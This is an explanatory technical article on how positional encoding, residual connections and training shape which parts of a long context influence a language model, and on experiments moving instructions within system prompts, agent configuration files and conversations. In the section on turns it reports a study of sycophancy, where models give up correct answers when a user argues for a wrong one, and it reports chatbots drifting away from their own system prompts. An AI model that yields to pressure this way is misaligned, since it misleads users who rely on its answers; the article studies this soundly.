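If slow pairs carry content and rotation gradually degrades them, a designer can stop rotating them. Barbero and colleagues tried this with a method they call *p*-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction *p* of the pairs. In the two-pair example, an unrotated slow pair contributes 1 at every distance, so B(314) rises from −0.01 to 1.99.

The experiment used 2-billion-parameter Gemma models trained from scratch with a context of about 8,000 tokens. On the Wiki dataset, perplexity was 4.463 with ordinary RoPE, 4.441 when only the fastest three quarters of the dimension pairs rotated, 4.530 when only the fastest quarter did, and 4.859 with no positional encoding. On the other dataset, ordinary RoPE and the three-quarters version had nearly identical perplexity. The improvement on Wiki is small, but it shows that a model can do without its slowest rotations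 at this context length. Removing the fastest rotations instead gave slightly worse results than removing the slowest.

Several current open models have adopted some version of this idea, usually alongside layers that are cheaper to run than full attention.

| Model | Layers | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 local, 10 global | In global layers, a quarter of the pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet, 16 attention | Partial |
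| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 full attention | None |

A local layer lets each token attend only to a window of recent tokens, while a global layer lets it attend to the whole context so far. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports a window of 1,024 tokens for Gemma 4 31B. According to *Gemma 4*, by the engineer jianyuh (2026), 25% of pairs rotate in the global layers. That share did worse than ordinary RoPE in Barbero and colleagues' experiment, but Gemma 4 uses it only in the global layers, so its local layers can still supply fine detail about position. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists partial RoPE for the Qwen3.8-27B design.

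Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has no explicit positional encoding in any layer. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka writes that it is the first such frontier-level model Raschka knows of. Other recent designs tend to keep RoPE in the local layers and drop it from the global ones. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, K3 gets position information implicitly from its Kimi Delta Attention layers. These layers update a fixed-size memory with each token, so the memory's contents depend on the order of the tokens.

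Designs like these can block direct attention to distant instructions in some layers, which is a blunter effect than RoPE's. When Gemma 4 31B begins its reply, an instruction 9,041 tokens back is outside the window of all 50 local layers, so the reply's tokens can attend to it directly in only 10 of the 60 layers. An instruction 41 tokens back is within reach in all 60 layers until the reply is about 1,000 tokens long, when it also drops out of the local windows. Information from either instruction can still travel through the tokens in between.

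Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, adds a different restriction. It replaces K3's 24 full-attention layers with layers in which a learned component selects up to 2,048 positions for each query. At any step, this component can select a rule at the top of the context, however far away it is, but if it doesn't, the model can't attend to the rule in those layers.

The preference for recent text remains even when the rotation is removed. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso et al., 2026) studies models that alternate local layers with global layers that have no positional encoding. A local layer with a window of 64 tokens roughly averages the last 64 values. Neighbouring tokens share 63 of those values, tokens two apart share 62, and tokens more than 64 apart share none. Nearby tokens therefore end up with similar vectors, and a later global layer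 can learn to give higher scores to keys that resemble the query's own neighbourhood.

Dawes and colleagues found this recency bias in models of up to 350 million parameters. It was present before training and grew stronger during it. They also found it when they replaced the local attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention. Smaller windows gave a steeper bias and, in the main experiments, better predictions. Before training, the similarity falls with distance inside the window and is flat beyond it. If that shape persists in large models, the bias would help an instruction just before the reply but would affect instructions 4,500 and 9,000 tokens away almost equally.

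### What training decides

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie investigated why models favour slow pairs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with random weights, all frequencies contributed about equally to attention scores. After training, most of the contribution came from a narrow range of low frequencies. The pattern was much the same for general instructions and school maths problems, which suggests that it is a lasting feature of the weights rather than a response to each prompt.

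They then built artificial data in which they could control how far useful information extends. Each sequence of 4,096 tokens was divided into blocks, and the tokens in a block shared a hidden value, blurred by noise. A small two-layer model had to recover the token 16 places back. As the researchers lengthened the blocks from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the model relied on lower frequencies. Its typical frequency was about 3.02 divided by the block length, compared with the π divided by block length that their theory predicts. At the predicted frequency, a pair of dimensions makes half a turn over the useful range. A faster pair would give two different distances the same angle, while a slower one would separate distances less clearly.

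These results also qualify the idea that fast pairs handle position and slow pairs handle meaning. A slow pair still encodes distance, but more coarsely. Training that often rewards a model for using distant text should push it towards frequencies that span those distances. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie did not test this with instructions, but a model must use distant text to follow a system prompt throughout a long conversation.

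Some positional methods give training less control than RoPE does over how attention changes with distance. ALiBi, for example, subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens, whatever they contain, while RoPE has no such penalty. Wu and colleagues (2025) find that RoPE's slowly rotating dimension pairs produce some decay with distance, but much less than a direct penalty does, and that the causal mask counteracts this decay over several layers.

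RoPE allows a head to attend strongly to a token at any distance. It still favors nearby tokens somewhat, because a key that matches the query at close range tends to match less well farther away. A larger base slows this decline, and dimension pairs without rotation avoid it. Training determines which frequencies the heads use and whether the keys of a developer's rule match the reply's queries.

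A late instruction may still work better than an early one in a given model, because of RoPE or for other reasons. But a developer can't infer that from the model's use of RoPE, because two models with the same rotation can learn to use distant text differently.

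## Why the start and end of a context carry most influence

A model's reply depends on dozens of layers, so we can't tell how distance affects the whole model from how it affects one head. Researchers who test whole models often find that text at either end of the context has more effect than text in between. Nelson Liu and colleagues named this pattern "lost in the middle" in 2024. According to Veseli and colleagues, studies that found the pattern used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while some later studies with other models and longer inputs did not find it. The transformer's design explains part of the pattern, and training and context length explain some of the rest.

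### Counting the routes through the layers

An example with three tokens shows how the direct and indirect routes from an early token to a later one add up. In this example, each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. Each row below shows how one token divides its attention.

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ 1/2&1/2&0\\ 1/3&1/3&1/3\end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the three tokens contribute equally to token 3. In the second layer, token 3 again attends evenly to all three, but tokens 2 and 3 now contain some of token 1. Token 1 therefore contributes through itself (1/3 × 1), through token 2 (1/3 × 1/2) and through token 3 (1/3 × 1/3), for a total of 0.61. Token 2 contributes 0.28 and token 3 only 0.11. These three numbers are the last row of the matrix product *AA*. With ten layers, token 1 would contribute more than 99%.

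Wu and colleagues prove that in a model made only of causal attention layers, with limits on the size of the learned matrices, the share of each later token's representation that comes from the first token approaches 1 as layers are added, even when attention is uneven. Softmax gives every token allowed by the causal mask a weight above zero, so each layer adds a route back to the first token. The first token attends only to itself, so a route traced back to it stays there.

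Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens, as the local layers of Gemma 4 do, slows the drift of influence towards the start, but the first token still eventually gets all of it. If the first several tokens could all attend to one another, they would share that influence.

An encoding that favours near tokens pulls the other way. Wu and colleagues calculated the balance for ALiBi with a penalty of *m* per token of distance. After *t* layers, influence peaks at a distance of about

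$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.1, influence peaks about 300 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers moves the peak to about 600 tokens back, while doubling the penalty instead moves it to about 145. So every head in a model can give more weight to nearer tokens while text some distance back has the most influence on the model as a whole.

### What the residual connection changes

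Deep models do not in practice collapse onto their first token. The proof leaves out the residual connection, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put it back. They describe each layer by

$$R = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, in which every token keeps only its own content, and λ is the share of the result that comes from attention, between 0 and 1. With λ = 1/2, the three-token example becomes

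$$R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ 1/4&3/4&0\\ 1/6&1/6&2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

After two layers, the middle token has the least influence on token 3. Token 1 contributes 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 ≈ 0.32, token 2 contributes 1/6 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 ≈ 0.24, and token 3 keeps 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.44 of its own content.

The table repeats the calculation with other settings. In its last row, each step back halves the attention weight.

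| Two layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Half attention (λ = 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| A fifth attention (λ = 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Half attention, near tokens preferred | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove general versions of these shifts. Each further layer of causal attention moves influence towards the start. A stronger residual connection, which means a smaller λ, moves it towards the end, and so does any encoding that gives nearby keys more weight. The proofs assume that a later token's attention always lies further towards the end than an earlier token's, and this held almost exactly in the models they measured. Together, the three effects often produce a U-shaped curve, but not always, as in the last row of the table, where influence rises steadily towards the end.

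In a very deep model, later tokens keep some of their influence if the sum of λ over all layers stays bounded as layers are added. If the sum grows without bound, the first token ends up with all the influence. Even a constant λ of 1/2 therefore leads to this collapse. A token that keeps half of its content at each of 36 layers retains about one part in 70 billion by the end.

### A test on ten models

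To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues needed a value of λ for each layer of a real model. They took it from the lengths of the vectors. Suppose a layer's input has length 10, its attention output has length 2, and their sum has length 10.4. The attention output contributes 2 by itself but only 0.4 when added to the input. The average of the two, 1.2, is about 12% of 10.4, so λ is 0.12. (These lengths are invented.)

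They then compared the predicted influence of each position with its measured influence in ten models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters. They measured influence by how strongly a small change to a token's input vector would affect the probability of the model's predicted next token, and averaged this over many texts so that the content of any one text mattered little. They tested each model on three collections of text, for a total of 30 settings.

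To score each prediction, they calculated how far influence would have to move along the context to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the context's length. The average distance was 0.09 with the measured values of λ, 0.60 with λ fixed at 1/2, and 0.62 with attention only. The attention-only prediction puts nearly all influence on the first token, so its error of 0.62 means that the measured influence was centred roughly a little past the middle of the text. The start had extra influence, but the later part of the text had more in total.

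For ALiBi models, the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalties and λ, with no information about the text. This is good evidence that the design shapes the curve. For RoPE models, removing the content would also have removed the rotation, so the prediction had to use attention patterns averaged over real text. Herasimchyk and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the attention output in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change at both ends in all 24 comparisons.

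However, most of the texts were only 256 tokens long, which is shorter than many system prompts. Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured influence on the next token of ordinary text, where the last few words matter a lot because the next word has to fit them. An instruction can strongly influence the next token without the model obeying it. They leave even the link between this influence and finding facts for later work.

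### Present at birth or learned in training

The values of λ came from trained models. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that this makes the case for a purely architectural cause partly circular, because training could have produced the values that give the curve its shape. Chowdhury therefore studied networks with random weights, in which queries and keys are unrelated. This makes attention close to even, so the matrix *A* from the three-token example describes each layer well.

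For long contexts and attention alone, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token a fraction *x* of the way through the context after *H* layers:

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{(\ln (1/x))^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

With one layer, influence is the same at every position. With three layers, a token 1% of the way through the context has about 44 times the influence of a token halfway through. The residual connection adds a separate spike at the last token, which makes the overall curve U-shaped.

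Chowdhury found this curve in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B that read 2,048 tokens. Removing RoPE hardly changed it, which makes sense because rotating a random vector gives another random vector. The fully trained model still had the curve, but the ratio between its highest and lowest points had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. The trained model also had sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents, the peaks appeared at the joins, so the model was responding to content as well as position.

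Thus a U-shaped influence curve can arise without training or RoPE. But a randomly initialized network has this curve and can't answer any question, so the curve alone doesn't determine how well a model can use text in the middle. Chowdhury accepts that training aimed at the middle of the context might overcome the bias.

Normalisation may also contribute. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, Junu Kim and colleagues (2026) found that LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector, makes attention scores in the second layer of a simplified model favour recent tokens, even when the model has residual connections. The three-force theory has no term for this effect. Its close fit to the ALiBi models suggests that it can predict the overall curve without one, though the measured λ might already include some of the effect.

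The best evidence that training contributes to this pattern comes from a small experiment by Wu and colleagues. Their networks read eight labelled items and then had to label a ninth that matched one of them. When the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions during training, the networks favoured early positions, more strongly with more layers, but showed no U-shaped pattern. When the match was always first or last in training, two-layer networks with RoPE did worst when it was in the middle. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour only the first position.

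These results are compatible with Chowdhury's, because one experiment measures accuracy and the other measures influence in an untrained network. A model's design gives it a starting bias, which the training data can strengthen or add to.

### Distance and dilution

Adding text to a document after an instruction puts the instruction further from the reply and adds tokens that compete for attention. As more tokens compete, the instruction's share of attention falls. This is called dilution, and it would happen even if distance had no effect on attention.

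Suppose a 50-token instruction competes with *N* other tokens in one head. If every instruction token has a score Δ higher than every other token, after the division by √*d*, the instruction's share of the attention is

$$\frac{50\,e^{\Delta}}{50\,e^{\Delta} + N}$$

For the instruction to get half the attention, 50*e*^Δ must equal *N*, so Δ = ln(*N*/50). With 1,000 other tokens, Δ is ln 20, or about 3.0, and with 100,000 it is ln 2,000, or about 7.6.

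| Other tokens | Share with equal scores | Share with an advantage of 3.0 | Advantage needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 9,000 | 0.55% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 7.6 |

If the scores stayed the same, a head that gives an instruction half its attention in a short prompt would give it only 1% in a prompt a hundred times as long. The increase in the instruction's score needed to prevent this grows slowly with the length of the text. For a hundred times as much text, the score must rise by 4.6, whatever share of attention the instruction had at first. In a head whose queries and keys have 128 numbers, that means adding 52 to the dot product before scaling.

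The sum does not depend on the order of the tokens. Moving an instruction from above a document to below it brings it closer to the reply, but the same number of tokens still compete with it. A late position therefore reduces the effect of distance but does not reduce dilution. Repeating the instruction does reduce dilution, because doubling the number of tokens that carry it has about the same effect as adding 0.7 to their score.

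Researchers can separate the effects of distance and competition by adding text in different places. Text added before a late instruction increases the competition from other text but not the instruction's distance from the reply, while text added between an early instruction and the reply increases both.

### System prompts in long conversations

A conversation also adds tokens after the system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to answer in French and the other to sound very happy. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the reply followed the system prompt.

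In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama-2-chat-70B, the model gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are now old, so these results are little guide to how fast a current model drifts.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to its system prompt was declining. In one head of Llama-2-7B, the share of attention on the prompt stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply after the other speaker's next message. If attention were simply diluted across tokens with equal scores, the share would decline smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. They attribute the sharp drop to the new material another speaker brings in, since the model's own words stay close in meaning to its prompt. They show that this pattern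 would occur in a simplified model of how token vectors spread out.

In Kruthof's more recent comparison with users who only typed "Continue", what the other party wrote again seems to have mattered more than the amount of text.

Li and colleagues also tried to reverse the loss of attention, with a method called split-softmax. If the system prompt has a total share π of a head's attention, the method raises it to

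$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and scales down the weights on all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20, and the rest of the context falls from 0.96 to 0.80. With *k* = 1 nothing changes.

Split-softmax made the model follow its system prompt more consistently but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also lowered the score. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax generally worked at least as well as repetition. When Li and colleagues compared the two turn by turn, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. Repetition used more of the context, but any developer can do it, while split-softmax requires access to the model's internal calculations.

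### How a prompt fades

A falling share of attention doesn't prove that a prompt is losing its effect. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured the effect more directly by giving a model two different prompts, each followed by the same text, and comparing the vectors the model computed for that text. Any difference between the vectors had to come from the prompts.

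The difference shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens *t* since the prompt:

$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

In the deeper layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference 1,024 tokens after the prompt is about 8% of the difference 16 tokens after it. The difference between two unrelated sentences was larger to begin with than the difference between two sentences that differed in one word, but it faded at about the same rate.

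Surprisingly, the prompt's influence faded more slowly in untrained networks with the same design. Xiang explains this by separating two routes. A token can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to a later token that has already absorbed something from the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. In an untrained Pythia-160m, relay supplied 73% to 97% of the remaining difference in every layer after the first. Training weakened relay within about a billion tokens. A rule at the top can therefore reach the reply through the document below it, but in this model that route became less effective during training.

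Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference can't exceed

$$C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where *P* is the length of the prompt, *L* the number of layers and *C* a constant that depends on the model. Eventually, then, the prompt stops affecting the next token except through the text that came after it. For a trained model, "eventually" is very far off. In the first layers of Pythia-160m, the limit would only start to matter at more than ten million times the length of the prompt, so it does not explain the measured rates.

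A prompt's influence can also last because it shapes what the model writes. Xiang let small models continue freely from different prompts and trained a simple classifier to tell the prompts apart from the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%, but it could not identify small details, phrasing or genre. This suggests that "answer in English" may last unusually long as an instruction, because every English sentence in the reply makes another one more likely. A rule such as "never mention prices" leaves no such trace in the text, so the model has to get it from the prompt each time.

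These measurements come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Chat training rewards a model for using its system prompt throughout a conversation, so the prompt's influence may fade much more slowly in a large chat model.

### Why attention weight is a poor measure of influence

Much of the argument about position relies on attention weights, which are easy to record. But a head multiplies each weight by the token's value vector, so a large weight on a short value vector adds little. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.60 to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 to an instruction, whose value vector has length 2. The first token then adds 0.006 to the update, and the instruction adds 0.10.

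The start of a context carries much influence because of attention sinks. A sink is an early token, usually the first, that draws much attention regardless of its content. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head must distribute its attention even when no token is relevant. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the position of the first token, which every other token can reach directly or through other tokens. Other researchers have found that sinks stay on the first token even when each token can attend only to a recent window, and that they weaken when a different function replaces softmax.

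Chowdhury argues that the design makes sinks inevitable even before training. Xiang's measurements count against this, at least if a sink is defined by its attention weight. In the layers of Pythia-160m that Xiang checked, the first token received no more than 0.3% of the attention until about 2 billion tokens into training. Its share later rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle and deeper layers. The early bias in total influence may come from the design, but the large attention weights on the first token appear to be learned.

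In Xiang's experiments, the attention weight on the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's influence faded only during a brief period early in training. Before that period, the weight didn't capture prompt information that arrived indirectly, through other tokens. Afterwards, attention sinks dominated the weights but carried nothing specific to the prompt. Li and colleagues' finding that attention to the system prompt stayed flat within each reply is therefore weak evidence that the prompt kept its influence there, especially since the measurements come from a single attention head.

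Changing a model's attention gives better evidence than recording it. Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of prompt tokens. The bonus grows with the length of the text, enough to cancel dilution when attention is spread evenly. In the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m, it lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong bonus on another stretch of text lowered α only to 0.53. The two bonuses raised the model's perplexity by 16% and 10%, respectively.

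Small chat models also followed an instruction more reliably when a half-strength bonus made them attend to it more. With the system prompt "answer only in French" and replies of 2,048 tokens, the share of replies entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The larger 1.5B model started at 84% and reached 94% to 100%, and a constant bonus worked as well for it as a growing one. The bonus also made the models write more about the instruction itself. For the 1.5B model, the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this was filler written because the test forced the model to continue after its story had ended. In eight-turn conversations, the gains in following the instruction were small and could be due to chance, since each condition had only 32 conversations.

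### When the start loses its advantage

Veseli and colleagues saw the advantage of the start fade once the input filled about half the context window in all six of their models, whose windows ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. An input of 4,000 tokens is half of the smallest window but only 3% of the largest. The mask and the residual connections probably aren't the only causes of the advantage, because their effect should depend on the number of layers and tokens, not on the most tokens a model can take.

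This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether text in the middle is at a disadvantage. The studies that found a disadvantage mostly used inputs that filled less than half the context window, while some that did not find one used inputs of about 100,000 tokens. When the input filled the whole window, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about a passage at the end, less well about one in the middle and worst about one at the start.

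Distance must matter in some way, because dilution alone can't explain the change. At any given length, a passage competes with the same number of tokens whether it is at the start or the end, yet accuracy fell substantially only when the passage was at the start. Training is a plausible cause, since the effect depends on the fraction of the window filled rather than the number of tokens. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the disadvantage of the middle is strongest in short inputs because models train mostly on short texts. If so, models would also have had little training in using text from the far end of a full window.

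Position mainly affected whether the models found the right information. Each reasoning question was paired with one that asked only for a fact needed to answer it. When a model got that fact right, its accuracy on the reasoning question varied much less with position, and for Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B it was almost the same at every position. If instructions work in the same way, a model is more likely to overlook a badly placed instruction than to find it and misapply it.

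In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in short contexts. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3, up to 50 one-fact sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe the topic. The models used the first quarter of the sentences most and the last quarter least. Shuffling the sentences changed the results by only about 5%, so the pattern was not mainly due to Wikipedia articles putting important facts first.

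Inputs this short are a small fraction of these models' windows, so the advantage of the start agrees with Veseli and colleagues, but the weakness of the end does not. The difference between the tasks may explain this. To answer a question with one right answer, the model has to find that answer wherever it is, while a request to describe a topic lets it choose what to include. A model that worked through the sentences in order and stopped when its answer seemed long enough would leave out the last ones, even if it could have used them. Shuffling the sentences would not reveal this, because the model could work through the new order in the same way.

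Tao and colleagues suspect that training makes models favour early text, but they did not test this. They found that Llama 3.2 90B used the sentences in a supplied text much more evenly when the prompt told it to rely only on that text and to draw evenly on all parts of it.

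## Does moving an instruction change whether it is followed?

Influence on the next token and accuracy at finding a fact are only indirect evidence of whether a model follows instructions. A more direct test puts the same instruction in different positions, with nothing in the context to contradict it, and counts how often the model follows it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that ran versions of this test had different results, partly because they moved instructions by very different distances and often changed something else at the same time.

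### Within a short set of instructions

Developers write project rules in a configuration file that coding agents such as Claude Code read at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether a rule's position in that file affects whether the agent follows it. The rule told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". In 50 sessions without the file, the agent wrote 524 functions and never added the comment, so any such comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

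McMillan made five versions of a 250-line file, each with the rule on a different line, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 50 sessions with each version. This gave roughly 500 functions per position.

| Line of the rule | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

If position had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up most of the time (p = 0.83). The results show no dip in the middle. The observed gap between the first and last lines was 5.9 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so the true gap could be anything from about 0 to 12. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects larger than about 6 points is therefore too strong. The margin is also probably too narrow, because it is about what one would get by treating all the functions as independent, and functions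 from the same session tend to resemble one another. The experiment is compatible with no effect and with a moderate advantage for the top of the file.

File length also seemed to matter little. With the rule at the top, compliance was 60.0% in a 25-line file and 64.0% in a 500-line one, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one.

The number of functions the agent had already written mattered more. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. At that rate, a rule that the agent follows 70% of the time would be followed about 57% of the time ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it. Distance may contribute, because every function puts more text between the rule and the next place where it applies, but distance alone would not explain why the decline varied so much by task and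 type of file. Compliance fell steeply when the agent built an analytics page and did not decline overall when it added a login system, although both tasks took about the same number of functions. Even on the analytics page, compliance stayed high in page and layout files, while in component files it fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards.

Researchers have also moved instructions within lists. Elder and colleagues tested five open models on 538 queries and broke down the results by each instruction's place in a list of up to ten. They found no consistent relationship across models between an instruction's place and whether it was followed, and instructions in the middle were not generally followed less often. An individual model could still follow instructions in some positions more often than in others. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* found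 that some models favored later constraints.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, did find an effect of order. They attached ten different sets of seven constraints to each of 200 tasks and arranged every set in 12 orders, which made 24,000 prompts. They called a type of constraint hard if models seldom followed it, and scored each order by

$$\text{CDDI} = \frac{N_{\text{con}} - N_{\text{dis}}}{N_{\text{pair}}}$$

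N_con is the number of pairs in which the harder constraint comes first, N_dis is the number in which the easier one comes first, and N_pair is the total number of pairs. An order from hardest to easiest scores 1, and the reverse scores −1. Seven constraints make 21 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the hardest-first order gives (20 − 1)/21, or about 0.90.

Most of the six models did best when the hardest constraints came first. Llama-3-8B followed 53.3% of constraints in the easiest-first order and 61.0% in the hardest-first order. Each figure is based on 14,000 constraints, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the best order, however, Llama-3-8B followed all seven constraints in only 3.5% of prompts. None of the six models is newer than 2024.

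The average conceals large differences between types of constraint. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Constraint on | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the reply | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| Start or end of the reply | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% |

Language and punctuation constraints are hard, so they moved from late in the list to early, and they account for most of the gain. This model followed a rule like "answer in English" more than twice as often when it came early. Content constraints are easy, so they moved later, and the model followed them slightly less often. These results fit an advantage for the top of the list. But the model followed keyword constraints more often even though they moved later, and its performance on length constraints hardly changed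 even though they moved earlier. Averaging over all types at each position, as Elder and colleagues do, could hide such differences.

The pattern changed when the user gave the constraints one message at a time and the model rewrote its reply after each. In the easiest-first order, Llama-3-8B met only 16.6% of the content constraints, which came early, and 62.6% of the length constraints, which came late. Each rewrite can break a constraint from an earlier message. Putting the hardest constraints first still gave the best overall compliance, about 25 points higher than the easiest-first order for the two Llama 3 models.

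### Around a long document

Those lists and files are short. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) moved an instruction within United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They removed sentences from the reports and asked models to choose the missing sentence from a set of candidates. The instruction and candidates normally came after the document. In two other versions, they came just after the opening section or in the middle.

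Accuracy rose for blanks near the instruction and fell for blanks further away. When the instruction came at the end, models often skipped blanks near the beginning, and moving the instruction closer to those blanks reduced the omissions. Veseli and colleagues similarly found that position mainly affects whether a model finds the relevant text.

In this task, an instruction's closeness to the blank also seems to matter more than whether it comes before the blank. An instruction placed just after the opening section helped with blanks in that section, even though the causal mask prevents those earlier tokens from attending to it. This counts against one argument for putting instructions first, that the model can then use them while processing the document.

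However, the candidates moved with the instruction, so a model may do better because it can compare the candidates with nearby text, whether or not it needs the instruction nearby. The task is also very hard for these models. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 21% accuracy with the instruction at the end. The effect might be smaller on a task they can do well.

### Between roles and between turns

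*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested instructions about how to do a task. Agents had to check a set of files by opening each one individually, although they also had a tool for checking many at once. Shin used the log of tool calls to calculate the share of files that the agent opened individually.

In 192 sessions, Shin put the instruction in the system prompt, in the user's message or in a tool's description, or repeated it. Compliance was lowest, at 26%, when the instruction was in the tool description, and highest, at 65%, when it was repeated. If Shin divided the sessions evenly, each arrangement had 48, and the margin of error on each average is at most 14 points. The 39-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps between the other placements might be.

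These placements differ in more than position. A tool description covers what a tool does and how to call it, so the model may apply a rule written there only to that tool. Models may also have learned in training to give such text less authority. The 26% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of distance.

Shin reports that position explained 8.9% of the variance in compliance and the content of the instruction 35.8%, about four times as much. The two figures seem to come from different experiments. The content figure comes from 240 sessions in which six models received one of four wordings: a bare "check these files", a ban on batch reading, an appeal to the authority of a senior auditor, or an urgent deadline. The models never complied in the 60 sessions with the bare wording, so much of the effect of content may come from whether the prompt made the required method clear. The ratio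 also depends on which placements and wordings were compared, and more extreme placements or more similar wordings would have changed it.

Changing the wording affected Claude Sonnet 4 more than any change of position did in the tests above. Its compliance rose from 0% with the bare wording to 100% with the ban. Wording also mattered for GPT-4o, which stayed at 0% with the ban but reached 62% with the appeal to authority.

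Moving an instruction from one turn of a conversation to another can change what it applies to. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues came across this while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up its answer when the user objects (*Are You Sure You're Sure?*, 2026). In their test, a model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then argued for a wrong option. They put an instruction to reply with only a letter either in the original question or in the user's objection.

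Moving the instruction from the objection to the question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. Both models answered the same 36 questions, with 20 sampled replies to each. The difference between the models is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0059), although neither change is conclusive by itself. The wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two positions. In a second test, with open-ended questions, Gupta and colleagues kept the wording identical when they moved the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in 5.1 points less often, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed.

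Giving in to an objection isn't the same as disobeying a format instruction, but the lengths of the replies are direct evidence of whether a model followed the instruction. In the multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B's median reply to the objection was one character long when the instruction was in the objection and 284 characters long when it was in the question. The model may have lost track of the earlier instruction, or it may have reasonably taken it to apply only to the first answer. Qwen3-4B replied with one character in both cases.

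### Repeating the instruction or the whole prompt

A developer can repeat an instruction in two places instead of choosing one. Repetition worked best of Shin's four arrangements. In another of Shin's experiments, a single correction partway through the session made the agent comply in all 30 sessions with the bare wording. But repetition also adds emphasis, since people tend to repeat what they care about, and a correction indicates that the model has made a mistake. Either could raise compliance even if position had no effect.

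Most other tests of repetition measure whether the model's answers are correct. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the whole prompt twice in a row to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even with the causal mask, every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy.

When models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four improvements and about as many losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97% on a test of finding the 25th name in a list of 50.

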